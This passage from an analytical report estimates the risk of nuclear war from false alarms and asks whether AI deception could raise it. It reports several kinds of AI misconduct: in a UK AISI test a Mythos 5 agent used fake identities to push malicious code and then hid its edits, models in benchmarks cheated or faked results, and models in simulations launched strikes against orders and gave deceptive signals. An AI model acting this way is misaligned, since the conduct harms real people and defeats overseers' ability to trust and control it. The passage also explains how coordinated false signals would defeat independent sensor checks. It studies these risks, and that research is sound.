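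The table gives the main cause of each false signal and the main safeguard that kept it from escalating. Several cases had more than one cause or safeguard. The cause listed for Able Archer applies only if Soviet leaders did fear an attack.

| Case | Source of the false signal | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| B-59, October 1962 | Misread intention: warning charges and gunfire taken for an attack | A person's doubt: Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling |
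| NORAD, November 1979 | Machine fault: simulated attack data in the live display | A second sensor: radars and satellites showed no missiles. Calm relations also helped |
| NORAD, June 1980 | Machine fault: a failed chip altered the missile count | A second sensor: satellites and radars showed nothing unusual |
| Petrov, September 1983 | Machine fault: satellites took sunlight for missile launches | A person's doubt: the General Staff accepted Petrov's judgement |
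| Able Archer, November 1983 | Misread intention: an exercise that could have hidden an attack | Political context: Soviet observers knew the exercise, and American forces did not raise their alert |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | Human mistake: the launch notice did not reach radar crews | Further tracking by radar. Good relations probably also helped |

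## What near-misses allow one to infer

The inference from "it nearly happened by accident" to "a deceiver could make it happen" depends on two claims. The first is that false alarms and misunderstandings have carried a substantial chance of nuclear war. The second is that a false signal designed to mislead would be at least as dangerous as an accidental one. Historical data bear mostly on the first claim, and even there they are consistent with a wide range of estimates.

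### Seventy-seven years without a nuclear war

The United States has had a nuclear-armed rival since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and no country has used nuclear weapons in war since then. Laplace's rule is a common way to turn such a record into a probability. Under the rule, an event that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next one. If each year counts as a trial, 77 years without a nuclear war give a chance of 1/79, or about 1.3 percent a year.

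The rule assumes that, before any evidence, every annual probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each quiet year then makes the high values less credible. After *n* quiet years, the probability density for an annual chance *q* is (*n* + 1)(1 − *q*)^*n*, and its average is 1/(*n* + 2). The starting assumption is strange for nuclear war because it implies a 50 percent chance of war in the first year. Another standard starting point, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and would give an estimate of about 0.6 percent. The choice between them changes the estimate by a factor of two, and we can't settle it from history.

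An upper bound avoids that choice. If nuclear wars broke out at random at a constant rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years would be e^(−λ*t*). Setting that chance to 5 percent for 77 years gives λ = 3.0/77, or about 3.9 percent a year. This is the 95 percent upper bound, because at any higher rate, 77 years without a nuclear war would have had less than a 5 percent chance of happening.

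Below that bound, the long peace is weak evidence about the annual rate of nuclear war. A rate of 1 percent would give a 46 percent chance of 77 years without nuclear war, and a rate of 0.1 percent would give a 93 percent chance, so the record favours the lower rate by only two to one. Yet over a century, the higher rate means a 63 percent chance of at least one nuclear war, and the lower rate about 10 percent.

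*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) discusses other problems with simple counting. A count that starts in 1945 includes the Second World War and gives one nuclear war in 72 years, as of the paper's writing. But only one country had nuclear weapons then, and it had invented them during the war, which can't happen again. The danger also changes with politics, so a constant rate is an average over quiet decades and a few very dangerous weeks. And a count of wars leaves out the times when one nearly began.

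### How often a serious alarm might end in war

One can account for near-misses by writing the annual rate of nuclear war from serious alarms as *a* × *p*, where *a* is the number of such alarms per year and *p* is the chance that an alarm ends in nuclear war. If every alarm had the same chance, independently of the others, the probability that *k* alarms pass without nuclear war would be (1 − *p*)^*k*.

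Five of the six cases in the table above are fairly clear examples of alarm. The sixth, Able Archer, may not have frightened Soviet leaders very much. Surviving five alarms rules out only values of *p* above about 45 percent, because 0.55^5 is about 5 percent. Even if each alarm had a 40 percent chance of causing a war, all five would be harmless about 8 percent of the time. Lowering the upper bound on *p* to 1 percent would take nearly 300 serious but harmless alarms.

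A near-miss is evidence of both danger and safety. It raises the estimate of *a* because it shows that a frightening false signal can occur, and it lowers the estimate of *p* because something kept that signal from leading to war. The table applies Laplace's rule to *p* for different numbers of alarms since 1949. The highest number is about the size of Baum and colleagues' dataset, which has 60 incidents of very uneven seriousness.

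| Serious alarms counted | Estimated chance that an alarm ends in war | Resulting annual chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/7, or 14 percent | 0.9 percent |
| 20 | 1/22, or 4.5 percent | 1.2 percent |
| 60 | 1/62, or 1.6 percent | 1.3 percent |

Counting twelve times as many alarms barely changes the estimated annual chance of war. A long list of near-misses is therefore not much more worrying than a short one if all that is known about each incident is that it ended harmlessly.

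People usually know more about near-misses than how many there were, and the details matter more. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that B-59 had a 10 percent chance of ending in nuclear war and the other four alarms had a 1 percent chance each. Together they would have produced an expected 0.14 wars in 77 years, or a risk of about 0.2 percent a year. Raising the figure for B-59 to 50 percent would raise the annual risk to about 0.7 percent. The estimate depends almost entirely on a judgement about one submarine, and historians disagree about it. Baum and colleagues decided not to rate how close the incidents they studied came to war because experts disagree so much.

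Surviving all five near-misses is only moderate evidence that the safeguards are strong rather than weak. If *p* were 1 percent, the chance of surviving all five would be 95 percent, and if *p* were 30 percent, it would be 17 percent. Someone who had thought these two values equally likely should now be about 85 percent confident in the lower one. That is some comfort, but a 15 percent chance that nearly one serious alarm in three leads to nuclear war would still be a very good reason to worry.

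### Two published models

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses a more detailed version of the alarm model to estimate the chance that the United States or Russia would mistake a false alarm for an attack by the other and fire what it believed was a counterattack. The model is a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause a disaster. Some events in the tree cause the disaster only in combination, and others are alternative ways of reaching the same point.

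The tree follows the American sequence of conferences. A signal from one sensor system leads to a missile display conference, where staff investigate it. If a second system supports the signal, they hold a threat assessment conference, and if they still have high confidence in it, they hold a missile attack conference, which includes the president. From 1977 to 1983, the United States held between 43 and 255 missile display conferences a year, and either zero or two threat assessment conferences. No American alarm is known to have reached the top level. Barrett and colleagues count only one case at that level in any country, the Norwegian rocket of 1995.

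The model treats false alarms as random events with a constant average rate, and multiplies that rate by the chance of passing each later stage. The time available affects the chance that staff have not yet explained an alarm when leaders must decide. If explaining one takes *y* minutes on average, and leaders have *w* minutes, that chance is e^(−*w*/*y*) under the model's assumptions. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about the middle of the range used in the model, only 0.3 percent of alarms would remain unexplained after 20 minutes, but 42 percent would after 3 minutes. In a crisis, an unexplained alarm may reach the president even if it comes from a single sensor system.

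Because many inputs are uncertain, Barrett and colleagues ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn from plausible ranges. The yearly chance of inadvertent nuclear war averaged 2 percent, the median was 0.9 percent, and 90 percent of the results fell between 0.02 and 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent. Crises account for about half the risk in the main version of the model, even though they occur only about once in 40 years in it and last less than a month.

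The weakest input is the chance that a leader would fire. For calm times, Barrett and colleagues had one case, Boris Yeltsin's decision not to respond to the Norwegian rocket. Laplace's rule turns that one harmless case into an average launch probability of one in three. They had no cases from a crisis, so they gave every probability from 0 to 100 percent equal weight, which averages one half. A leader warned of a single missile from a friendly country would surely be less likely to start a nuclear war than these averages imply. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method's shortcomings may be most obvious here. They also warn that the model leaves out many ways of failing, which would make the true figure higher, and that readers should pay more attention to the ranges than to any particular number.

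Consistent with the table above, when Barrett and colleagues assumed fewer false alarms, the estimated risk fell by less than the number of alarms did, because fewer past alarms also meant less evidence that officers would screen out the next one. They also checked their estimates against the absence of an inadvertent nuclear war in the 37 years from 1975, when they assume the current warning procedures began, to 2012. That record gives an upper bound of about 8 percent a year. Their average estimate is well below this bound, but so is almost every other estimate that has been seriously proposed.

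Baum and colleagues later extended the approach to 14 ways in which a nuclear war could begin. In six, a conventional war or crisis escalates until a state launches a nuclear first strike, knowing that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons. In the other eight, a state wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has begun, either because of a false alarm or because a nuclear weapon has gone off by accident, through terrorism or without authorisation. The total rate of nuclear war is the rate of serious threats times the chance that one leads to a first strike, plus the rate of false beliefs times the chance that one leads to a mistaken retaliation.

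They did not put a number on the total because they thought it would take too much guesswork. They describe an earlier model by the engineer Martin Hellman that shows where the guesswork comes in. Hellman used history to estimate the rate of events that could start a crisis like the one over Cuba (6 percent a year) and the chance that such an event becomes a crisis (one in three). He had no record for the chance that a crisis leads to nuclear use, or that nuclear use becomes a full-scale war, so he gave each a range of 10 to 50 percent. Multiplying these figures gives 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, and the 25-fold spread comes entirely from the two stages that have never happened in such a crisis.

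Governments do not appear to have a better answer. In a 2016 report on how misread signals could lead to a nuclear strike, RAND found no sign that the United States had a consistent method for assessing the risk of inadvertent nuclear war.

### Whether survivors see a biased record

Some researchers think the absence of nuclear war is even less reassuring than these estimates suggest, because people who died in one would not be here to count it. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) works this out for natural disasters. Let *P* be the chance that a disaster happened in some past period and *Q* the chance that humanity survives one. Among the histories in which humanity survives, the share that include a disaster is *PQ*/(1 − *P* + *PQ*). If *P* is 50 percent and *Q* is 10 percent, as in the paper's example of a gigantic volcanic eruption, only about 9 percent of surviving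 populations would find an eruption in their past. Survivors who took that as the true frequency would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, make the same point about events that would destroy the Earth. They avoid the bias by using the ages of planets and Earth's fairly late formation, and conclude that such events happen less than once in a billion years. Their method doesn't carry over to nuclear war, because we have no comparable data on other planets with nuclear weapons.

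Other writers reject the claim. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates from the historical record. The essay *Against Anthropic Shadow* uses the analogy of a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky. If someone simulated the planet's history many times, observers who saw a blue sky would tend to underestimate the danger. But an observer who already has the historical record learns nothing more about the danger from the sky's colour. The critics think that, once we have the record, we likewise learn nothing more about the danger from the fact that we exist.

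The disagreement is over whether people should treat their own existence as given or as part of the evidence. Let *S* be the chance of a period without a catastrophe, which is lower when the danger is higher, and let *Q* be the chance that people would survive a catastrophe. If people take their existence as given, the chance that they see a quiet record is *S*/(*S* + (1 − *S*)*Q*). When nobody could survive (*Q* = 0), this is 100 percent however great the danger, so they learn nothing about the danger from the record. If their existence is part of the evidence, the relevant figure is the chance that there was no catastrophe and that they are here to notice, which is still about *S*. On that view, a quiet record remains evidence of safety. The critics seem to be right about this, because a high danger would have made the present situation unlikely.

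Whether survivorship bias distorts the record makes little difference for nuclear war, because a large war would probably leave many survivors and a small one would leave nearly everyone alive. Suppose, pessimistically, that any nuclear war since 1949 would have halved the number of people who could study the question today. If the bias is real, the record would then favour a rate of 0.1 percent a year over 1 percent by about 1.5 to 1 instead of 2 to 1.

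Secrecy probably distorts the record more. Barrett and colleagues note that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s, and the dataset compiled by Baum and colleagues leans towards incidents involving the United States, which is relatively open about them. Unknown alarms in Russia or China would mean that alarms are more common than they seem, but also that more of them have ended harmlessly, so counting them could raise or lower the estimated risk.

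### Independent errors and coordinated ones

All of these estimates concern accidents, and the main protection against accidents works because two unrelated faults rarely coincide. Suppose two sensors each give a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. The chance that both do so together is the chance that the first errs multiplied by the chance that the second errs *given that the first has*. If the faults are independent, that is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

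If a deceiver could always supply a matching false signal to the second sensor, the chance of that sensor confirming a false alarm from the first would rise from one in 1,000 to nearly 1. The joint error rate would then rise from one in a million to nearly one in 1,000, although neither sensor had become less reliable on its own. Even a deceiver that matched the signals only one time in ten would make the joint rate 100 times higher than if the errors were independent.

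Past accidents were not completely independent either. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command simultaneously lost contact with the early-warning radar in Greenland and with NORAD. Officers feared an attack and ordered bomber crews to prepare for take-off, but the cause was a failed telephone switch in Colorado that served both lines. In May 1967, a solar storm disturbed radars in Alaska, Greenland and England at the same time, and NORAD worried that the Soviet Union was jamming them. Even rare shared faults can cause most joint errors. If one fault in 100,000 checks affected both sensors, the joint error rate would rise from one in a million to 11 in a million. These incidents support the worry about deception better than the more famous ones, because they show how persuasive a coincidence can be when people believe that their sources are separate.

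A crisis can weaken the check without any forged signals. Barrett and colleagues cite Blair's finding that, during the Cold War, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence (assessments of whether an enemy was likely to attack). Any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence warning. When officers already expected an attack, one false sensor reading could therefore produce such a warning, and the relevant error rate would be closer to one in 1,000. A deceiver might not need access to a second sensor if it could affect what officers expected. It is not publicly known whether this rule still applies.

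The model built by Barrett and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a deceiver could gain by choosing its moment. It includes nuclear terrorism that one side mistakes for an attack by the other, but assumes that terrorists do not choose when to attack. With launches in calm times ruled out, the median rate of top-level alarms from terrorism is less than one in a million per year. The rate is so low mostly because, in the model, the two countries are in a crisis only about 0.16 percent of the time, so an attack at a random moment would rarely coincide with one. An attacker that waited for a crisis would avoid those odds, though it might have to wait about 37 years on average unless it could provoke a crisis itself. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that the true risk from terrorism could be higher because their model may have missed important behaviour by intelligent adversaries.

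In these comparisons, 1 in 1,000 is the assumed rate at which the first sensor fails by itself, not the rate at which a deceiver would succeed. A deceiver's success rate against the sensor would depend on its access to the sensor network. It would be zero with no access, but might be close to 100% if the deceiver already controlled the network. Accidental failures also have far more opportunities to occur, because sensors monitor the sky continuously, while a deceiver might make only a few attempts before someone noticed.

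### False signals that nobody was trying to resist

Past false alarms were not designed to persuade anyone. In October 1960, a new American radar system in Greenland reported Soviet missiles with "99.9 percent certainty" when it had detected the rising moon. NORAD dismissed the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. Someone designing a false alarm would have chosen a different week. If people came close to believing signals as poor as this one, they might well believe more convincing ones.

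The staff who handled past false alarms were mostly looking for broken equipment and natural causes, not deception. Officers who expected forgeries could ask different questions, such as who could have written to a database or whether a report's sources were really independent, and they could keep some of their checks secret from outsiders. The error rate in past false alarms is therefore a poor estimate of the error rate among officers who are on guard against deception.

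One incident in the dataset gives a little evidence about deception. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet intelligence officer who spied for Britain and the United States, had a secret signal for warning them of a Soviet attack. The Americans received it on 2 November 1962, just after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The KGB seized the CIA officer who followed it up, and the Americans correctly concluded that the Soviet authorities had caught Penkovsky and that the warning was false. Baum and colleagues class this as a human error, but it looks more like misuse of a trusted channel. The Americans recognised the false warning because the timing was wrong and the KGB was there, and a more careful deceiver could have avoided both clues.

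Suspicion can also make a false alarm more dangerous. During the Cold War, NORAD worried that an unexplained sensor failure might be sabotage, and in a crisis it was prepared to treat such a failure as a sign of attack. Officers who suspect interference may conclude that an enemy is preparing to strike, when in fact a third party interfered to make them think so. To be safer, they would have to consider that possibility, and they got little practice at that from the accidents of the Cold War.

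### From past accidents to an AI

The record supports a fairly strong claim about how warning systems and the people who use them make mistakes. Warning systems produce false signals all the time. People catch nearly all of them early, but a few get much further through the warning process, and different sources of warning can fail together. Experienced officers have briefly believed that an attack was under way when it was not. These findings don't depend on estimates of how close any incident came to war.

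It is less clear whether the conditions that kept those errors harmless will last. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that no Cold War proxy war grew into a war between the great powers because governments managed, sometimes only barely, a risk that was always high. Governments could talk to each other, had hours to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Kempkey and colleagues think AI may weaken some of these protections by shortening decisions and filling crises with false information. The absence of a great-power war can't show that they are right, because a low risk would also have produced it. But if they are right, the past value of *p* is a poor guide to its future value, even for accidents.

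The rate of nuclear war caused by AI deception would be the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds. We can't get either figure from history. There are no known attempts by an AI, but for nearly all of the 77 years no AI could have made one, so the lack of attempts is not evidence that future systems wouldn't try. People could have tried, but they had strong reasons not to want a nuclear war.

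A deception would have to pass four stages, and the near-misses provide evidence about only the last two: whether a false belief survives checking and whether someone acts on it. More accidental alarms would improve the estimates for those two stages, but would not show whether any AI would have a reason to cause a launch or the skill to reach the people who could order one.

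## How well AI systems deceive people, and whether they do so unprompted

An AI's ability to deceive people and its inclination to do so need separate evidence, because a system could have one without the other. For example, it might lie very well when told to but never lie otherwise. Persuasion experiments provide evidence mainly about ability, while evidence about inclination comes from tests in which nobody told the AI to deceive anyone.

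### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had proven skill at persuasion. Its four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

Three of the experiments tested changes in opinion. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, discussed it in writing with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further the AI systems moved it.

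| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics themselves, done about eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. The coaching did not make them significantly more persuasive, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

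The AI's lead seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of checkable claims closely predicted how persuasive a group was.

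Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants were bad at telling them apart. The result most relevant to deception is that the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether the participant felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with the control chat, the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased it by about 7 pence.

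Most of these effects faded. When participants rated the same policies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. No effect on donations was detectable after about four and a half months.

### Changing an opinion and planting a false fact

An official who receives a false report is in a very different position from a volunteer discussing public policy. The official can try to check whether a rival has moved its warheads by asking for satellite images or telephoning the rival, whereas a policy opinion usually has no correct answer to look up. Officials in a missile conference also hear from other people who have seen the same data, while the participants were alone with the persuader. A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is far short of the confidence most leaders would want before firing.

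The AI's advantage in deceiving people would probably be smallest in the minutes after a missile warning, when nobody has time to read dozens of claims. An AI that wrote daily intelligence summaries would have much more opportunity to deceive, because its job would be to produce many claims, and a few false ones might not stand out.

The effect fades, but that is less reassuring about a nuclear launch than about an election. A voter must stay persuaded until polling day, whereas a false belief might need to last only a few minutes to lead to a launch.

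Some beliefs that matter in a crisis are also closer to opinions than to facts. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that AI could make leaders overconfident, for example by convincing them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they are. He adds that the sophistication that reduces an AI's routine errors would also help it mislead people. Calabria offers an argument rather than an experiment. But nobody can look up, or detect by radar, how much of an arsenal would survive a first strike, so the persuasion results apply better to beliefs about that than to a report of missiles in flight.

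It is unclear how much studying a particular leader would help an AI persuade them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting results. One study found that messages an AI had tailored to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones, while another found that personalisation had only small effects. National leaders may be a special case because so much about their personalities and past decisions is public.

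### Fakes that reached officials and markets

Outside the laboratory, several fakes have reached officials or moved markets. In December 2016 a website published a fake story in which an Israeli defence minister threatened to destroy Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it sent troops to Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed the story and replied on Twitter that Israel was forgetting that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry said within about a day that the threat was fictitious. The fake was crude, and Asif could have quickly found out that the man it quoted had left office seven months earlier.

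On 22 May 2023, an image of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. One account that shared it was posing as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, briefly fell by about 0.3 percent. The local fire department said the same morning that there had been no explosion, and the index quickly recovered.

In mid-June 2025 someone using AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, began sending messages through the app Signal. The impostor contacted at least five people, including three foreign ministers. The State Department warned its diplomats in a cable dated 3 July. American officials said the attempts had failed.

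The two public fakes were exposed within about a day because many people saw them and some of them knew the truth. The private messages took longer to expose. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but a private fake would plausibly last longer, since only its recipient can notice something wrong. The record leaves out any fake that succeeded and stayed hidden, so we can't tell from it how often fakes succeed.

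Asif's reply was a tweet, not an order, and he had received no missile warning. Still, a senior official of a nuclear state made a nuclear threat because of a story he had not checked. People were responsible for all three fakes, so none of them shows whether an AI would deceive anyone unprompted.

### Deception during a British cyber test

Much stronger evidence about AI systems' inclination to deceive comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes an exercise in which AI agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated computer network. Seven models attempted it in a total of 122 runs. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally block misuse.

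Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into publicly used open-source software. It researched the volunteers who maintained the software, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of resulting real-world harm, but said that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

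Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, the deception was a by-product of the agent pursuing its task. Some features of the test encouraged this behaviour. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the intended limits. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had not seen a need to. But agents in other runs behaved this way even though they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge properly.

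Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3 percent), with both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions occurring in that one run. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs, which is still compatible with a rate of up to about 7 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The Mythos 5 figure is hard to interpret because its runs were not independent. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort.

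AISI could not say at first whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. A follow-up study makes misunderstanding a less convincing explanation. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions so far and repeatedly edited it to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The model attacked just as often. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. It also justified attacks by wrongly concluding that real targets were simulated, but it never mistook simulated targets for real ones. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning reasoning biased towards a conclusion that lets the model carry on with its task.

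Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. The AISI study is therefore stronger evidence of what a model will do to people it has good reason to think are real.

The British incident weakens the sceptical argument that an AI would deceive people only if someone built it with sinister goals, because the goal there was to solve an exercise. It is still hard to think of an ordinary task that a nuclear launch would help an AI complete, but misleading an official could help with some, such as getting a plan approved. If that happened during a crisis, the official's false belief could contribute to a war that the AI was not working towards, much as American feints may have contributed to the Soviet attack on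 the Korean airliner in 1983. This possibility falls between deception and accident, because the AI would mislead someone without aiming for a launch.

The incident is less alarming as evidence of how well AI systems can deceive people. One maintainer, whose role included checking other people's code, saw through a deception that used several fake identities. But the maintainer could take as long as necessary and lost nothing by refusing.

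### Rates of cheating and lying in laboratory tests

Researchers call it scheming when an AI pursues something its supervisors don't want and hides this from them. Laboratory examples are now common. Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents on agents that run on Chinese models and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 that described behaviour such as deception, self-replication or pushing against limits (*China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, The Straits Times). In one, agents lied about their capabilities to win a simulated business contract, and kept lying when told to try again. In another, an agent hid its failure to complete a task by faking results and files.

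The number of studies reporting deception doesn't show how often AI systems deceive people, though. Many of these tests were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and studies that find none are less likely to attract attention.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, publishes results from CheatBench, its test of how often models take illegitimate shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a cheating probability of 78 percent for Grok, 75 percent for both Gemini and DeepSeek, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 and 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the test, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes reduce cheating.

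Some of this cheating is deceptive, as when an agent fakes a 3D rendering with an image generator and presents it as finished work. Other cheating, such as looking up an answer key, may not mislead anyone, so the rates don't measure how likely a model is to lie to a person. The highest rate is about seven times the lowest, which suggests that a model's inclination to cheat depends heavily on how developers train it.

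A low score on one test may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic made both Claude Opus 5.5, which had the lowest cheating rate, and Mythos 5, which behaved worst in the British exercise. They are different models and the tests measured different things, but a government that chose a supplier by its CheatBench score could end up with a model that behaves badly in other situations.

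*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that put 12 models in simulated high-stakes settings. The models deceived people without being told to, and some launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Better reasoning ability did not reduce this behaviour. In those simulations the AI could launch the weapons itself, which no nuclear state is known to allow.

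### AI players in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the King's College London study that Singer mentions. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

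At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lesser step that the game's random accident rule then escalated. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering.

The rules probably explain some of this aggression, because the side that escalated further on a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Deadlines also made a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

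Payne says the models attempted deception spontaneously. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini 50 percent. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation, but exceeded them 70 percent of the time at middle levels. Payne reads this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it.

"Spontaneously" overstates how unprompted this behaviour was. Nobody told the models to lie, but they had to choose a signal and an action separately, and the game allowed the two to differ. The models were also partly playing a character. The game described one of the leaders as "cunning" and "unpredictable", and Claude explained one of its moves by its own "cunning and pragmatic nature".

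The order of play raises another doubt. According to one of the study's appendices, neither side saw the other's signal until both had acted, so a false signal could not have misled an opponent about the move it came with. It could only have affected later turns, through the sender's reputation. (Another passage in the appendices describes signals as communication within a turn, so the point is unclear.)

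*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the situation. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 responses.

These models were far more restrained than Payne's. In the escalation scenarios, each recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were more common, and the share of answers that recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for Z.ai's GLM. Averaged across the models, that share was 31 percent when the country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States.

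The answers were also unstable. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. This inconsistency is a good reason not to rely on such a model for advice, but it is not deceit. Jensen and colleagues did not measure deceptive signalling, because the models could only pick from a list of actions.

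The 95 percent and less than 2 percent figures differ partly because they are counted differently. Payne's figure is the share of games in which nuclear use occurred at least once, and the two players together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it. The rest of the difference presumably comes from the rules, the deadlines, the choice of models and facing an opponent that keeps escalating.

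Both studies test AI as a player or adviser in an imaginary crisis, and neither tests whether it can deceive real leaders. The opponents in Payne's games were other AI models, with no staff to question a signal and no satellites to check it against. The results are better evidence about the advice an AI might give than about how well it could deceive a president.

In the follow-up study, Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated even after being told they were real. This makes it harder to dismiss the games by assuming that a model would behave differently in a real crisis, though it might.

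### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI can deceive trained early-warning or command staff. Armed forces may have run such tests in secret, since they have good reasons not to reveal what fools their officers. The volunteers in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments had no training in spotting false reports and no colleagues to consult, and the software maintainer in the British incident was one person in a different job. Trained staff could be harder or easier to deceive than any of them.

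## What a deception would have to get past to cause a launch

Trained staff are only one obstacle between a lie and a nuclear launch. Which other obstacles matter depends on what the lie is about.

Writers on nuclear policy have described five main ways deception might lead to nuclear use. The table shows who would have to believe what in each case, and for how long. Forged messages take up two rows because a forged order would have to convince a missile crew, while a forged statement would have to convince a government.

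| Pathway | Who must be deceived | What they must believe | How long the belief must last | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False attack warning | Warning staff, then the leader | Missiles are on their way | About 15 minutes | Independent sensors, isolated networks, political context, leaders' reluctance |
| Forged launch order | Crews with nuclear weapons | The order is genuine | Minutes | Authentication codes, isolated networks |
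| Forged statement from a rival | A leader and advisers | The rival has declared war or is about to attack | Hours | Direct lines between capitals, political context, leaders' reluctance |
| Corrupted intelligence or advice | Analysts, advisers and the leader | A rival is preparing to strike, or a first strike would succeed | Hours to weeks | Checks on sources, political context, leaders' reluctance |
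| Wrong country blamed for an attack | Investigators and the leader of the country attacked | A particular rival was responsible | Hours to weeks | Forensic evidence, direct lines, leaders' reluctance |
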